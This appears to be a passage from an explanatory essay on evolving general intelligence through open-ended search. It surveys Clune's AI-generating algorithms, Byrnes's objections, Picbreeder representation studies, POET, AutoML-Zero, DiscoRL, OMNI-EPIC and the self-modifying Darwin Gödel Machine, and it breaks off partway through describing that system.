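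The remaining pillar is making the environments and tasks that train the learner, in a useful order. Clune considers this the hardest and least studied pillar. He doubts that a programmer could reach general intelligence by fixing a goal in advance, such as a high score on an intelligence test, and generating tasks that lead towards it. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman about breeding bacteria for their IQ. Every bacterium fails the test equally, so selection has no differences to act on until something about as clever as a child has already appeared. Clune prefers a process that keeps inventing problems and solving them, and he expects general intelligence to eventually be one of the solutions.

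Clune objects to calling this an "evolutionary approach" because the outer search could use gradient descent instead of mutation and selection. He takes only the arrangement of outer search and inner learning from evolution.

### What the precedent proves

Clune calls this the only approach that we can be certain will work, because it already has. Evolution on Earth shows that variation and selection can produce a mind without a designer, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they do. Earth is a single case, and anyone able to ask how often this happens must live on a planet where it did, however rare that is. Evolution also had a whole planet to work with, so its success does not show that a smaller-scale version would succeed.

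Evolution had no goal, which helps the advocates' case because it suggests that nobody needs to define or measure intelligence beforehand. Clune is content to recognise it when it appears. But it is not obvious why a process with no goal would arrive at intelligence rather than an endless variety of something else. Clune gives the example of an open-ended algorithm that produces new music for ever. He would hedge by running many lines of development at once, so that most could fail as long as a few succeeded.

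A better reason to expect intelligence is that learning helps with many different problems. A growing variety of problems might favour general learners, much as new sequences favoured quick learners among the sequence predictors. It might also favour a growing variety of specialists, as it mostly has among animals.

### What a shortcut may leave out

Nobody knows which features of natural evolution led to general intelligence. Clune's candidates include variety among creatures, with competition mainly between those that live in similar ways. He also stresses goal-switching, in which a solution developed for one problem proves to be the best available for another, as when radar technology was used to make microwave ovens.

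Clune suggests a test with two conditions for judging new environments. Agents trained in earlier environments should learn the new one faster than beginners would, which would discourage arbitrary puzzles that have nothing in common. They should also make progress in the new environment, which would exclude those that are too easy or too hard. Clune offers this as a starting point and says he does not have the answer.

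Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing answers are most of the problem. He expects so little from an attempt at artificial evolution because, in his view, getting it to work at all would take significant conceptual progress and a massive engineering effort. Programmers could try one world after another until something interesting began, but this would use up the computation their shortcuts were meant to save. His worry that shortcuts may block directions evolution needed applies just as much to Clune's abstractions.

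He is equally wary of assuming that a program has the full power of an idea just because it uses some version of that idea. AlphaZero's self-play, for instance, may lack most of what made competition between animals so productive.

Clune also considers self-play limited, because the world around the players never changes. He proposes describing environments in a way that can represent any possible one, which he calls "Darwin Complete". In principle, a recurrent network can do this, including sounds and opponents. He concedes that there may be too many environments to search, in which case programmers might restrict the search, for instance to worlds that obey our physics.

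Clune and Benson-Tilsen disagree about how much harm it does to restrict the search. Every restriction saves computation but rules out some environments, and nobody can tell beforehand whether those include a necessary stepping stone. Clune bets that researchers will find restrictions that do little harm. The record so far fits Benson-Tilsen's expectation better, since Tierra and its successors all slowed down, but they were all small systems.

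Clune expects a good abstraction of the role of environments to need orders of magnitude less computation than natural evolution used, but he gives no figure. He admits that it may still need orders of magnitude more than anyone had in 2019, and that this shortage favours human designers, whose methods need less. If vastly more computation became available overnight, he would be much more confident that his route would beat theirs.

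### Who writes the learning algorithm

Computer vision is the best example of learned designs replacing hand-made ones. Researchers first tried to program vision directly. They then designed detectors for edges and textures by hand and let an algorithm learn how to combine the results. From about 2012, networks that learned everything from the raw pictures did better. Clune sees the same history in speech recognition and translation, and expects it to repeat in the design of learning systems.

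Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, rejects this last step in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a post from the time of GPT-3. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, perhaps using automated search to adjust a few settings. In his preferred analogy, programmers take the place of evolution, the genome corresponds to the source code, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained model.

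Byrnes points out that engineers who imitate nature's designs rarely imitate the process that produced them. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this makes sense, because automated design suits algorithms that are too complicated to write by hand and quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks, which an outer search can test thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and Byrnes thinks it works by fairly simple principles, such as the principle that things are often made of other things.

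Slow trials would give the outer search very little information. Byrnes supposes that a candidate starting with no knowledge would need at least weeks or months to build a common-sense picture of the world. If a laboratory tested a thousand candidates in parallel for a month and kept the best, that choice would supply about 10 bits. Ten years of monthly rounds would supply about 1,200 bits, whereas the human genome can hold up to about eight billion bits. Byrnes expects that the programmers would instead look at each result, work out what had gone wrong and change the code themselves.

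He adds that an algorithm found by search may also run slowly. If the search builds everything out of one kind of neural network, it may have to imitate sorting a list by multiplying large tables of numbers. A programmer who knew the algorithm needed sorting would use an ordinary sorting routine, which could be orders of magnitude faster.

How strongly these objections apply depends partly on the kind of search. The speed penalty applies to a search over network connections, but a search that edits ordinary source code can use the same sorting routine a programmer would use. The shortage of information is less severe if early candidates live short lives in simple worlds, as the first animals with nervous systems presumably did. Using a language model to propose changes would also add a great deal of information that selection would not have to supply.

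The deeper disagreement is about how complicated a sufficiently good learning algorithm is. If Zador is right that evolution built a large stock of specific know-how into animal brains, the design may be complicated enough to meet Byrnes's condition for automating it. Byrnes thinks people learn almost all of their knowledge within their lifetimes, which would leave much less to design. He still expects a general intelligence to need several subsystems, corresponding roughly to the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and other parts of the brain, but he is confident that programmers can write and combine them. He cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, whose hand-written learning algorithm had many different components.

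There is only a little evidence that search can find a learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks most experiments of this type adjust the settings of a human design. The recurrent networks that learn through their activity are an exception, but they handled only simple tasks. GPT-3 is a harder case for his argument, because gradient descent produced a model that could learn some things from its input text. Byrnes grants this, but doubts that this sort of learning is enough for general intelligence, partly because the model can take in only a limited amount of text. He says a search might conceivably produce a system that starts out knowledgeable and then keeps learning without limit, and he considers this the most likely way for his argument to fail.

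### Building the machine by hand

Clune calls the usual approach to AI the manual path and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence. His "very partial" list of candidates has more than fifty entries, from ways of initialising a network to planning and theory of mind, and each has many variants. In the second phase, researchers must combine the right variants into a working machine. A component that helps in one combination may do harm in another, and faults are hard to find in a system of dozens of interacting parts that nobody fully understands. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had roughly six to thirteen parts. He thought the work might need something like the Apollo programme, whereas the research community rewards small teams for publishing several papers a year.

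Large language models are the obvious counterexample, because nobody had to assemble fifty separately discovered components to build them. Researchers chose a network design, the transformer, and a simple training objective, then trained larger models on more data. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was on Clune's list. The resulting models could translate, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Byrnes asked how anyone could look at GPT-3, with its simple learning algorithm, and conclude that such algorithms would never be enough.

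Clune had partly allowed for this. He wrote that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but that a system which learned everything from a few basic principles would look more like his own approach. That answer concedes too much. People chose the transformer and its learning rule rather than finding them through an outer search, so the success of language models cannot count as a success for AI-generating algorithms. Their success does fit his observation that learning tends to replace hand-coded knowledge, but it also removes much of the reason to think that human designers will get stuck.

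Benson-Tilsen draws a more cautious conclusion from the same models. He says that, because of them, people should expect general intelligence somewhat sooner than they did, and should also conclude that writing fluently about a subject takes less general intelligence than they had thought. On this view, the manual path has made a lot of progress in some areas and may still stall in others. Advocates of open-ended search have suggested two areas where it might.

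### Choosing what to learn from

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that as models have improved, the difficulty has shifted from learning to finding the right data to learn from. They call model A more general than model B on a given set of tasks if A meets a minimum standard on more of them and does at least as well as B on every task where B meets that standard. If A passes sixty tasks out of a hundred and B passes fifty, A is more general only if it also does at least as well as B on the fifty that B passes. By "general intelligence" they mean a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense.

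Jiang and colleagues give the example of a digital assistant that answers questions, buys things and books taxis. If its developers train it once on a fixed collection of conversations, it will soon lack information about recent events and new products. Training it in a simulator has a similar drawback, because even if it explores everything in the simulator, it can never encounter a problem that the simulator's programmers left out. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose an outer loop that keeps searching for new data or new simulated environments, while an inner loop trains the model on what it finds. The outer loop should search for problems at the edge of what the model can do, because the model learns little from problems that are much too easy or too hard. This criterion resembles Clune's test for new environments.

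Jiang and colleagues conclude that increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if open-ended exploration keeps broadening what the system can do. Part of this follows from their definition, since a system that never meets anything new cannot keep adding abilities indefinitely. But general machine intelligence is a fixed standard, and a very large fixed collection of data might be enough to reach it. The system would still need to explore when given work that nobody had prepared it for, but this exploration could be temporary, like a person's when starting a new job.

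The argument also leaves open who does the exploring. The developers of a language model can notice where it fails, collect new data and train it again. They act as the outer loop, just as programmers take the place of evolution in Byrnes's analogy. Jiang and colleagues make a good case that somebody or something has to keep choosing new problems. To show that an automated search will choose them better than people do, they would also need evidence that people are too slow or run out of ideas.

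### How a network is organised inside

The other suggestion is that today's training methods produce networks that perform well but are badly organised internally. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred one of them by choosing among fifteen pictures at a time. A Picbreeder network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the same architecture random connection values and training it by gradient descent until its output matched the skull.

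Drawing each neuron's activity as a picture also shows how each network builds up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network was an irregular patchwork through all twelve inner layers and became symmetrical only at the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. Some single changes to the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or made the skull wink and left the rest intact, whereas single changes to the trained network distorted the whole picture.

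Kumar and colleagues call the good kind of organisation a unified factored representation, which stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. In a fractured entangled representation, several unconnected parts do the same job, and changing one feature disturbs others. They attribute the difference to the order in which features were discovered. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any image looked like a skull, so every later feature could build on it. Gradient descent instead optimised directly for the finished picture.

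They suspect that large models have the same fault, which would make them poor at handling unfamiliar problems and slow to build on what they have learned. The evidence is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had separate procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 got both right, but it is impossible to tell from correct answers alone whether its training merged the procedures or simply covered more cases.

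Kumar and colleagues mostly acknowledge the comparison's limits. It concerns small networks that each draw a single picture, and they do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general. Woolley and Stanley had earlier given Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm the same pictures as fixed targets and got more bloated networks, so mutation alone does not explain the result.

The two remaining possible explanations are the lack of a target and the visitors' taste. People like symmetry, and they tend to choose pictures that look as if they could evolve into something interesting. In his 2019 paper, Clune reported that networks evolved by novelty search, which has no human judges, adapted to new tasks no faster than other networks. This is one result in a different setting, but it suggests that human taste may account for much of what Picbreeder achieved. If so, an automatic search would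 need a substitute for that taste.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether good organisation helps with later learning. Networks commonly lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They trained each network to change one part of its picture, for example by opening the mouth, and then to restore the original. They repeated this thirty times and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. In four tests, the Picbreeder networks forgot less than networks trained by gradient descent. When the new material was an X painted across one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a great deal. Good organisation therefore protected old knowledge only when the new material fitted that organisation. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more.

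These results support the claim that organisation matters, but open-ended search may not be the only way to get it. In the same experiments, Lehman and Stanley trained new networks by gradient descent to copy the internal organisation of the Picbreeder ones, and this also reduced forgetting. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a team that includes both Lehman and Stanley, went further and did without a model to copy. They added a second network that tries to compress the internal activity of the first and then reconstruct it. Training the first network then means reducing a combined score:

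total loss = error on the task + λ × error in the reconstruction

λ sets how much the reconstruction counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so counting the reconstruction pushes the first network to become more organised. In pictures of a butterfly, this sometimes produced much more symmetrical inner patterns, although the results varied with the random starting values.

Sheppard and colleagues also trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97 and measured how long it took to solve the other half. With a standard method that keeps connections small, it took a median of 98,000 training steps. Adding the best version of the second network reduced this to 8,000, not counting the work of training that network. When they removed the standard method, one version failed in seven of eight runs.

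Both tests are tiny compared with training a language model, but they weaken the argument that well-organised networks require an open-ended search. The evidence comes partly from the people who had made that argument. If a similar addition worked in large models, human designers could get well-organised networks without switching to open-ended search.

### Starting from a trained model

Advocates can also reply that open-ended search need not start with random networks. The outer loop that Jiang and colleagues describe could choose problems for a large language model. Clune suggested in 2019 that an environment generator might use the internet to set tasks from textbooks and videos. He also expected a general intelligence built by either route to speed up work on the other. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody yet had a definitive method for combining open-ended search with training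 large models, but they saw no reason in principle against it.

Starting from a trained model would get the search past the early stage at which Benson-Tilsen expects nothing to happen. The model might also stand in for Picbreeder's visitors, because it has learned from human writing what people find interesting. But the success of natural evolution would then be weak evidence that the search would work, because evolution did not start with anything learned from humans. It would also mean little to say that open-ended search would reach general intelligence first, since human designers would have built its starting point.

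Whether the combination would work depends on what language models already contain. Benson-Tilsen notes that animal breeders succeed without understanding how their animals work, because they select from stock that evolution has already refined. He thinks general intelligence would come substantially sooner if researchers could vary and select among working copies of human brains, but he does not consider language models comparable. In his view, their concepts are mostly fixed and come from the data, whereas people readily form new concepts and reshape old ones.

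This is his judgment, not a measured result, and he wrote it before the current models existed. If it still holds, a search that starts from a language model would have plenty of knowledge, but the search itself would have to find the ability to form new concepts. If the models already have some of that ability, selection could strengthen it, as breeders strengthen traits their animals already have.

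## How interacting subsystems can generate programs that learn

A search can supply its own problems without a language model. One part generates problems, another generates agents that try to solve them, and a rule determines which problems and agents are kept. As the agents improve, the old problems stop separating good agents from bad ones, so the rule starts to select harder problems, and these change which agents survive.

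Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley built a simple version in 2017 from mazes and neural networks that steered through them. A maze could reproduce only if at least one network solved it, and a network could reproduce only if it solved at least one maze. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, report that the mazes became more complex and the networks kept evolving to solve them. But the system discarded any maze that no current network could solve, even if one could have learned it with practice. Networks also gained no advantage from doing better on a maze they had already solved. Gregor and Besse (2021), in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, say the system behaved somewhat like a random walk through solvable mazes.

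### One cycle of POET

POET, which Wang and colleagues built at Uber's AI laboratory, gives its agents time to practise. Its problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses, and its agents are small neural networks that control a two-legged walker. Each course is described by a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of its ground, and has its own walker. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained network.

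The walker earns points for moving forward, loses some for tilting and for using force, and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

POET can copy a course once its walker scores 200. It changes the numbers that define each copy at random, so one copy might gain low stumps and another a gap. It then tries the original course's walker on each copy and discards those where the walker scores below 50, which are too hard for now, or above 300, which are too easy. Among the rest, it gives priority to those that differ most from the courses it has already had.

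Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker, which POET trains with an evolution strategy, a descendant of the Berlin method of the 1960s. At each step, it makes 512 slightly different versions of the network, scores them all, and shifts the connection strengths towards the versions that did well. In outline:

change in θ = α × (1/nσ) × [E₁ε₁ + E₂ε₂ + … + Eₙεₙ]

Here θ is the list of connection strengths, εᵢ is the random direction in which version i differs from θ, and σ sets how far the version is from θ in that direction. Eᵢ is that version's score, n is 512, and α sets the length of the step.

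At regular intervals, POET also tries each walker on the other courses. If a walker from another course scores higher than the current one, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of it replaces the current walker. The main runs kept at most 20 active courses, removing the oldest when a new one would exceed that limit.

These transfers sometimes helped in ways nobody would have planned. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle without standing up. At iteration 400, POET made a new course from the flat one by adding small stumps, which kept tripping the crouching walker. Over several hundred iterations, the walker on the new course learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied it back to the flat course, where it beat the old walker. With 3,000 iterations of training, the upright walk scored 349 on flat ground and the crouching one 309.

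### Comparison with direct training

Wang and colleagues took five of the courses that POET had invented and solved, and used the same evolution strategy to train new walkers on each from scratch. They made five attempts at each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to count as solving a course. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stop in front of a dangerous obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. They got stuck in the same way as the robots in the dead ends of Lehman and Stanley's maze.

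Building up the difficulty gradually was also not enough. The researchers started a walker on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards a target course, moving the walker on whenever it scored 200. They graded each target by how many of three features (stump height, gap width and roughness) reached a demanding level. The gradual method often solved courses with one demanding feature, but it fell well short of solving those with two or three. Without transfers, POET itself never solved a course with all three.

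This is good evidence that a branching set of problems can lead to skills that a straight path misses, but weaker evidence about efficiency. The researchers chose the targets from problems POET had already solved, so POET could not fail on any of them. They also matched the amount of training for the gradual method to that of the target's own line of ancestors, which left out the training of the rest of POET's population. Solving one particular course with POET would require a whole run, and Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee reaching any target chosen in advance.

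### Courses created and solved over time

The original POET could vary only a few numbers, each with a maximum, so it would eventually run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead draws each course with a small neural network, like those behind Picbreeder's pictures, that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Mutations can add neurons to this network, so the landscapes can become more intricate without a fixed limit.

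The researchers had no short list of numbers with which to compare courses, so they measured how new a course was by how the walkers ranked on it. Suppose that walkers A, B and C come first, second and third on flat ground. Their ranks, rescaled to run from 0.5 down to −0.5, are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On slightly rougher ground the order stays the same, so the distance between the two courses is 0. On a course with high stumps, C comes first because it walks with one leg raised, and A comes last. The ranks are now −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, so this course counts as new. On the original type of course, this measure needed about 82 per cent more computation than the hand-made one to produce the same variety, but it requires no description of the terrain.

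Wang and colleagues also made the test for transfers stricter. In the original POET, an agent from another course replaced the current one in about half of all attempts. With the stricter test, this fell to 22 per cent, and the system produced equally varied and difficult courses with a fifth less computation. Many of the earlier replacements were probably due to chance.

To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that each run created and solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker eventually solved it. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the enhanced version, it rose almost linearly until the experiment ended at 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses,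 which needed more training before they could have offspring.

This count is harder to inflate than the activity statistics that Maley's simple models passed, because a minor variant of a course adds nothing to it if existing walkers can already cross that variant easily. The count does not measure how sophisticated the walkers have become. Wang and colleagues concede that a world of obstacle courses is finite and that the count would probably stop rising eventually. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or about 17 seconds per iteration, and the iterations had to run one after another.

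### A solution, a learner, or the process that makes learners

The network that controls each POET walker stays fixed while the walker moves. All improvement comes from the evolution strategy outside the network, so POET evolves solutions to the problems it generates, but not programs that learn.

A search can instead evolve a learner, like the sequence predictor that kept a table of which symbol followed each pair. It can also evolve the process that makes learners, by changing how it produces variants, which tasks it sets or how it chooses parents. Researchers can tell a learner from a solution by changing the problem, but they would see an improvement in the process only over many generations, as better learners began to appear more quickly.

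Claims about open-ended search often confuse one of these with another. A program that invents endless obstacle courses may never produce anything that learns, and a program that produces a good learner may keep searching exactly as its programmers specified. The Berlin researchers' method changes the search process in a small way, by adapting the size of its random steps during the search. Programs that rewrite their own code are a much more ambitious example.

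### Evolving learning code from basic mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve learners with as little human design as they could. Each candidate is a program with three functions, all of them empty at the start:

- Setup runs once and can put starting values into memory.
- Predict reads an example and writes an answer.
- Learn runs after each prediction in training, sees the correct answer, and can change what is in memory.

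Each instruction applies one operation to the numbers, vectors or matrices in a small shared memory. The 65 available operations are of the kind people typically learn by the end of high school. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. After training a program, they run only Predict on new examples to see how much the program has learned. A program's score is its median result over several tasks.

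The search repeatedly removes the oldest program, picks ten others at random, and copies the best of them, usually with a mutation. A mutation can insert or delete an instruction, change what an instruction reads or writes, or replace a whole function with random instructions.

Programs that learn are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues tested random programs on data with a straight-line relationship. They made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the length of each function. Even so, only about one program in 10⁷ did better than a standard hand-written learner. On other easy tasks, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line data, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

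A further experiment shows the difference between a solution and a learner. The researchers generated data with small two-layer "teacher" networks and searched for programs that reproduced their outputs. When they scored every program on the same teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote its connection strengths directly into the code. When they scored programs on many teachers, up to a hundred, stored numbers no longer worked because each teacher had different connection strengths. Evolution then found a program that learned those strengths. Its Setup function filled two layers of connections with small random values, Predict passed the example through both layers, and Learn calculated the error and sent corrections back through the layers. This is backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the corrections for gradient descent. But the researchers had again restricted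 the operations to those that such a network needs.

They lifted these restrictions for the main experiments, in which programs learned to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs. The best evolved program classified 84.1 per cent of new photographs correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7 per cent for a simpler linear method. It also did slightly better than the two-layer network on three other sets of pictures. It had evolved several techniques that people already used, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining the connection strengths from different moments in training.

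The main experiments used 10,000 processes, each able to evaluate 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. A run usually lasted five days, enough to evaluate between 9 × 10¹² and 4 × 10¹³ programs. The result was a modest improvement on a type of network people had known for decades.

People also still made many of the important choices, including the tasks, the scoring, the division into three functions and the list of operations. The programs had no loops, so the search had to discover each layer of a network separately. The programs also handled one example at a time, which ruled out some standard techniques, and they could not express the convolutions that were then essential to the best image-recognition networks. After the search, the researchers tuned the winning program's constants on the full-sized pictures. In some cases they had to find and rewrite lines that happened to give good values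 on the original tasks but would not have elsewhere.

AutoML-Zero is the clearest example of search finding a learning algorithm rather than only adjusting one that people have written. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's prediction that people will write the learning algorithm for a general intelligence, because people had written an equivalent of the algorithm it found long before the search found it.

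### A learning rule found by gradient descent

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards but isn't told which action was right, so it needs a rule for turning rewards into corrections. DQN, a well-known human-designed method, trains a network to estimate future reward. The target for each estimate is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the situation the agent has reached.

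Researchers have also trained such rules automatically. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a complete rule, learned on toy problems, that was competitive with human-designed algorithms on a challenging benchmark. The search also determined what the agent should predict. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) used an evolution strategy as the outer search, but only to find one function in a template that already guaranteed, in theory, that the agent would keep improving.

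In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published a rule of this kind in *Nature*, produced by a method called DiscoRL. The independent researcher Gaspard (2026) explains in *GREMLIN* that the rule is a neural network, called the teacher, which reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions. The teacher outputs the probability with which the agent should have chosen each action and the values it should have predicted. The agent then adjusts its connections to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

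The researchers used gradients rather than evolution for the outer search. Because an agent's learning is a series of calculations, they could work out how a small change in the teacher's connections would affect the agent's later rewards, and adjust the teacher accordingly. This gives a correction for every connection instead of one score per lifetime, which eases the shortage of information that Byrnes described, provided the rule is differentiable. The work supports Clune's combination of outer search and inner learning, but provides little evidence that evolution would have found the same rule.

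Oh and colleagues trained the released version of the rule, Disco103, on 103 games designed by people, using 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. New agents can use the rule unchanged on other games. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), it matched or surpassed human-designed rules on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter game benchmarks.

Gaspard tested Disco103 on sixteen artificial games created after Oh and colleagues trained it. DQN had a higher average score on at least nine of them. Of six games designed by people, Disco103 did better than DQN on two and worse on four. Gaspard's agents were small, read short lists of numbers instead of images, and had 4 million steps to learn, whereas DiscoRL's training used image-reading agents with lifetimes of 20 to 200 million steps. The tests show that the rule is not always the best choice, but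 they probably understate how well it works in the conditions it was trained for.

### A world without an outer loop

In POET, AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL, a program outside the agents measures their success and decides how to change them. Gregor and Besse, at DeepMind, propose a world without such a program, an objective or built-in agents. It consists of elements that each contain a small neural network and exchange signals and energy with their neighbours. An element with enough energy can write new settings into a neighbour. Only groups of elements that bring about more groups like themselves persist.

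Gregor and Besse give two reasons to think that such a world could contain a general intelligence. First, the learning algorithms people write for neural networks are all sequences of simple operations, which the world's elements could carry out together. Second, the brain seems to work by local updates, in which each cell and connection changes according to what is happening around it, so a fairly simple rule repeated in many elements might be powerful enough. Neither reason helps estimate how often a general learner would arise in such a world, or how long that would take.

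In the ideal version, an element could copy its learning rule into a neighbour but leave the connections untrained, so that the neighbour would have to learn from scratch. It could also pass on what it had learned, or help to build a group of elements better than its own. The improved groups could then build still better ones, so the process that makes learners would itself evolve. Gregor and Besse believe that intelligence would eventually improve itself in this way.

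The system they built is much simpler. On a grid of up to 400 by 400 cells, each cell had an ordinary recurrent network whose connections stayed fixed throughout its life. Cells obtained energy by converting chemicals, and passed on their connections with small random changes. Two species often lived side by side, and in some places the cells had moved the chemicals around, which created different conditions for other species. But the program had to add new random cells whenever fewer than a tenth were alive, and no learning rule evolved. Gregor and Besse say that their design for evolving learners still needs a good general learning rule that evolution can modify. So far, the design has been tested only with networks that do not learn by changing their connections.

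### Who sets the space of problems

The most common objection to these systems is that their makers decided in advance what kinds of problem could arise in them. A walker that could cross every landscape would still only be able to walk. POET changes the terrain but always rewards the same thing, and Wang and colleagues left the evolution of new rewards for later work.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) try to remove this limit by generating the problems as computer code. One language model is given some related tasks from an archive, including failed ones, and describes a new task in words. Another turns the description into a program that sets up the world, moves it forward in time, awards points and decides when an attempt is over. If the code does not run, the model gets the error messages and up to five chances to repair it. A further check compares the task with similar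 ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. The system then trains a simulated robot on the task, and a separate program checks whether the robot has succeeded.

Because the reward is part of the code, the same scene can be used for several tasks, which was not possible in POET. With a ball and a moving target, for example, one task might be to hit the target and another to steer the ball around it without touching it.

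In principle, a general programming language can describe any environment that a computer can simulate, which is what Clune meant by "Darwin Complete". But in their experiments, Faldor and colleagues restricted the code to one physics simulator and gave the robot six possible actions. They share Clune's worry that such a space may be too large to search, because it contains endless tasks that a robot could learn but nobody would care about, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. The language model's knowledge of what people find interesting helps to avoid these tasks. This makes the search more practical, but it brings back human influence in another form and may exclude useful stepping stones that look pointless to people. The system also evolves only problems and solutions, while the learning algorithm stays the same throughout.

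In the main experiment in 2026, Gaspard looked for a source of problems that needed neither human games nor a language model. Random neural networks determined how each game responded to the player's actions and awarded points. Gaspard kept only games in which a standard learner did better than constant or repeating actions, and chose sixteen of them. Gaspard then used DiscoRL's method to train a new teacher on these games, starting from random connections.

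The trained teacher did better than the untrained one on all sixteen games, on four others from the same family, and on six games that people had designed. In LunarLander, where the player must land a spacecraft, agents averaged 47 points with the trained teacher and −185 with the untrained one. DQN averaged 188 and beat the new rule on all six human-designed games. The experiment shows that training on artificial problems can improve a learning rule's performance on human-designed ones, but not how reliably the method works, because Gaspard trained only one teacher.

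The sixteen games stayed the same during training, so the teacher's progress did not affect the problems it faced. GROOVE, an earlier system that Gaspard describes, did adjust its problems according to how far the current learning rule lagged behind a reference algorithm, but all of those problems were grid worlds.

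## Agents that evolve their own code with language models

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and almost everything it produced was useless. A language model trained on a large amount of human code proposes changes that are much more likely to work.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable a language model's guesses are. They took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program during a search, gave each prompt to a model ten more times, and ran the resulting programs. Typically, all ten ran and the evaluator accepted them. The new programs were hardly ever identical to the original, but they typically achieved about three-quarters of its score. Ordinary prompts may do worse, since each of these had already led to a success. Even so, the model's guesses were far more reliable than AutoML-Zero's random mutations.

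The model's training also helps direct the search toward changes worth trying. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that earlier self-modifying programs had to search through something like assembly code or raw connection strengths, whereas a language model can use words to reason about a change. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules for solving problems, but it relied heavily on its user to throw out the bad ones. When a language model proposes changes and an automatic test judges them, a person has to do much less of that work.

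### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold gives the model its instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and controls what happens next. Because the scaffold is code, a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in *Goedel Machines*, changes its own code only when it finds a proof that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a practical AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test and adds an archive of past agents.

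The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Another test, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in six programming languages.

A run starts with one simple agent in the archive. On SWE-bench, this agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The editing tool could only replace whole files.

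Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being the parent is proportional to its weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents with few such children. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has four such children, while agent B solves 30 per cent and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and B's is about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so B is slightly more likely to become the next parent despite its lower score. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

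Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, and the hidden tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a feature request. The parent implements the request in its own code, which produces a child.

The child first tries ten tasks. If it can edit code at all, it tries another 50. If it then solves more than 40 per cent and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it tries 140 more. The system archives any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it does worse than its parent, and discards the rest.

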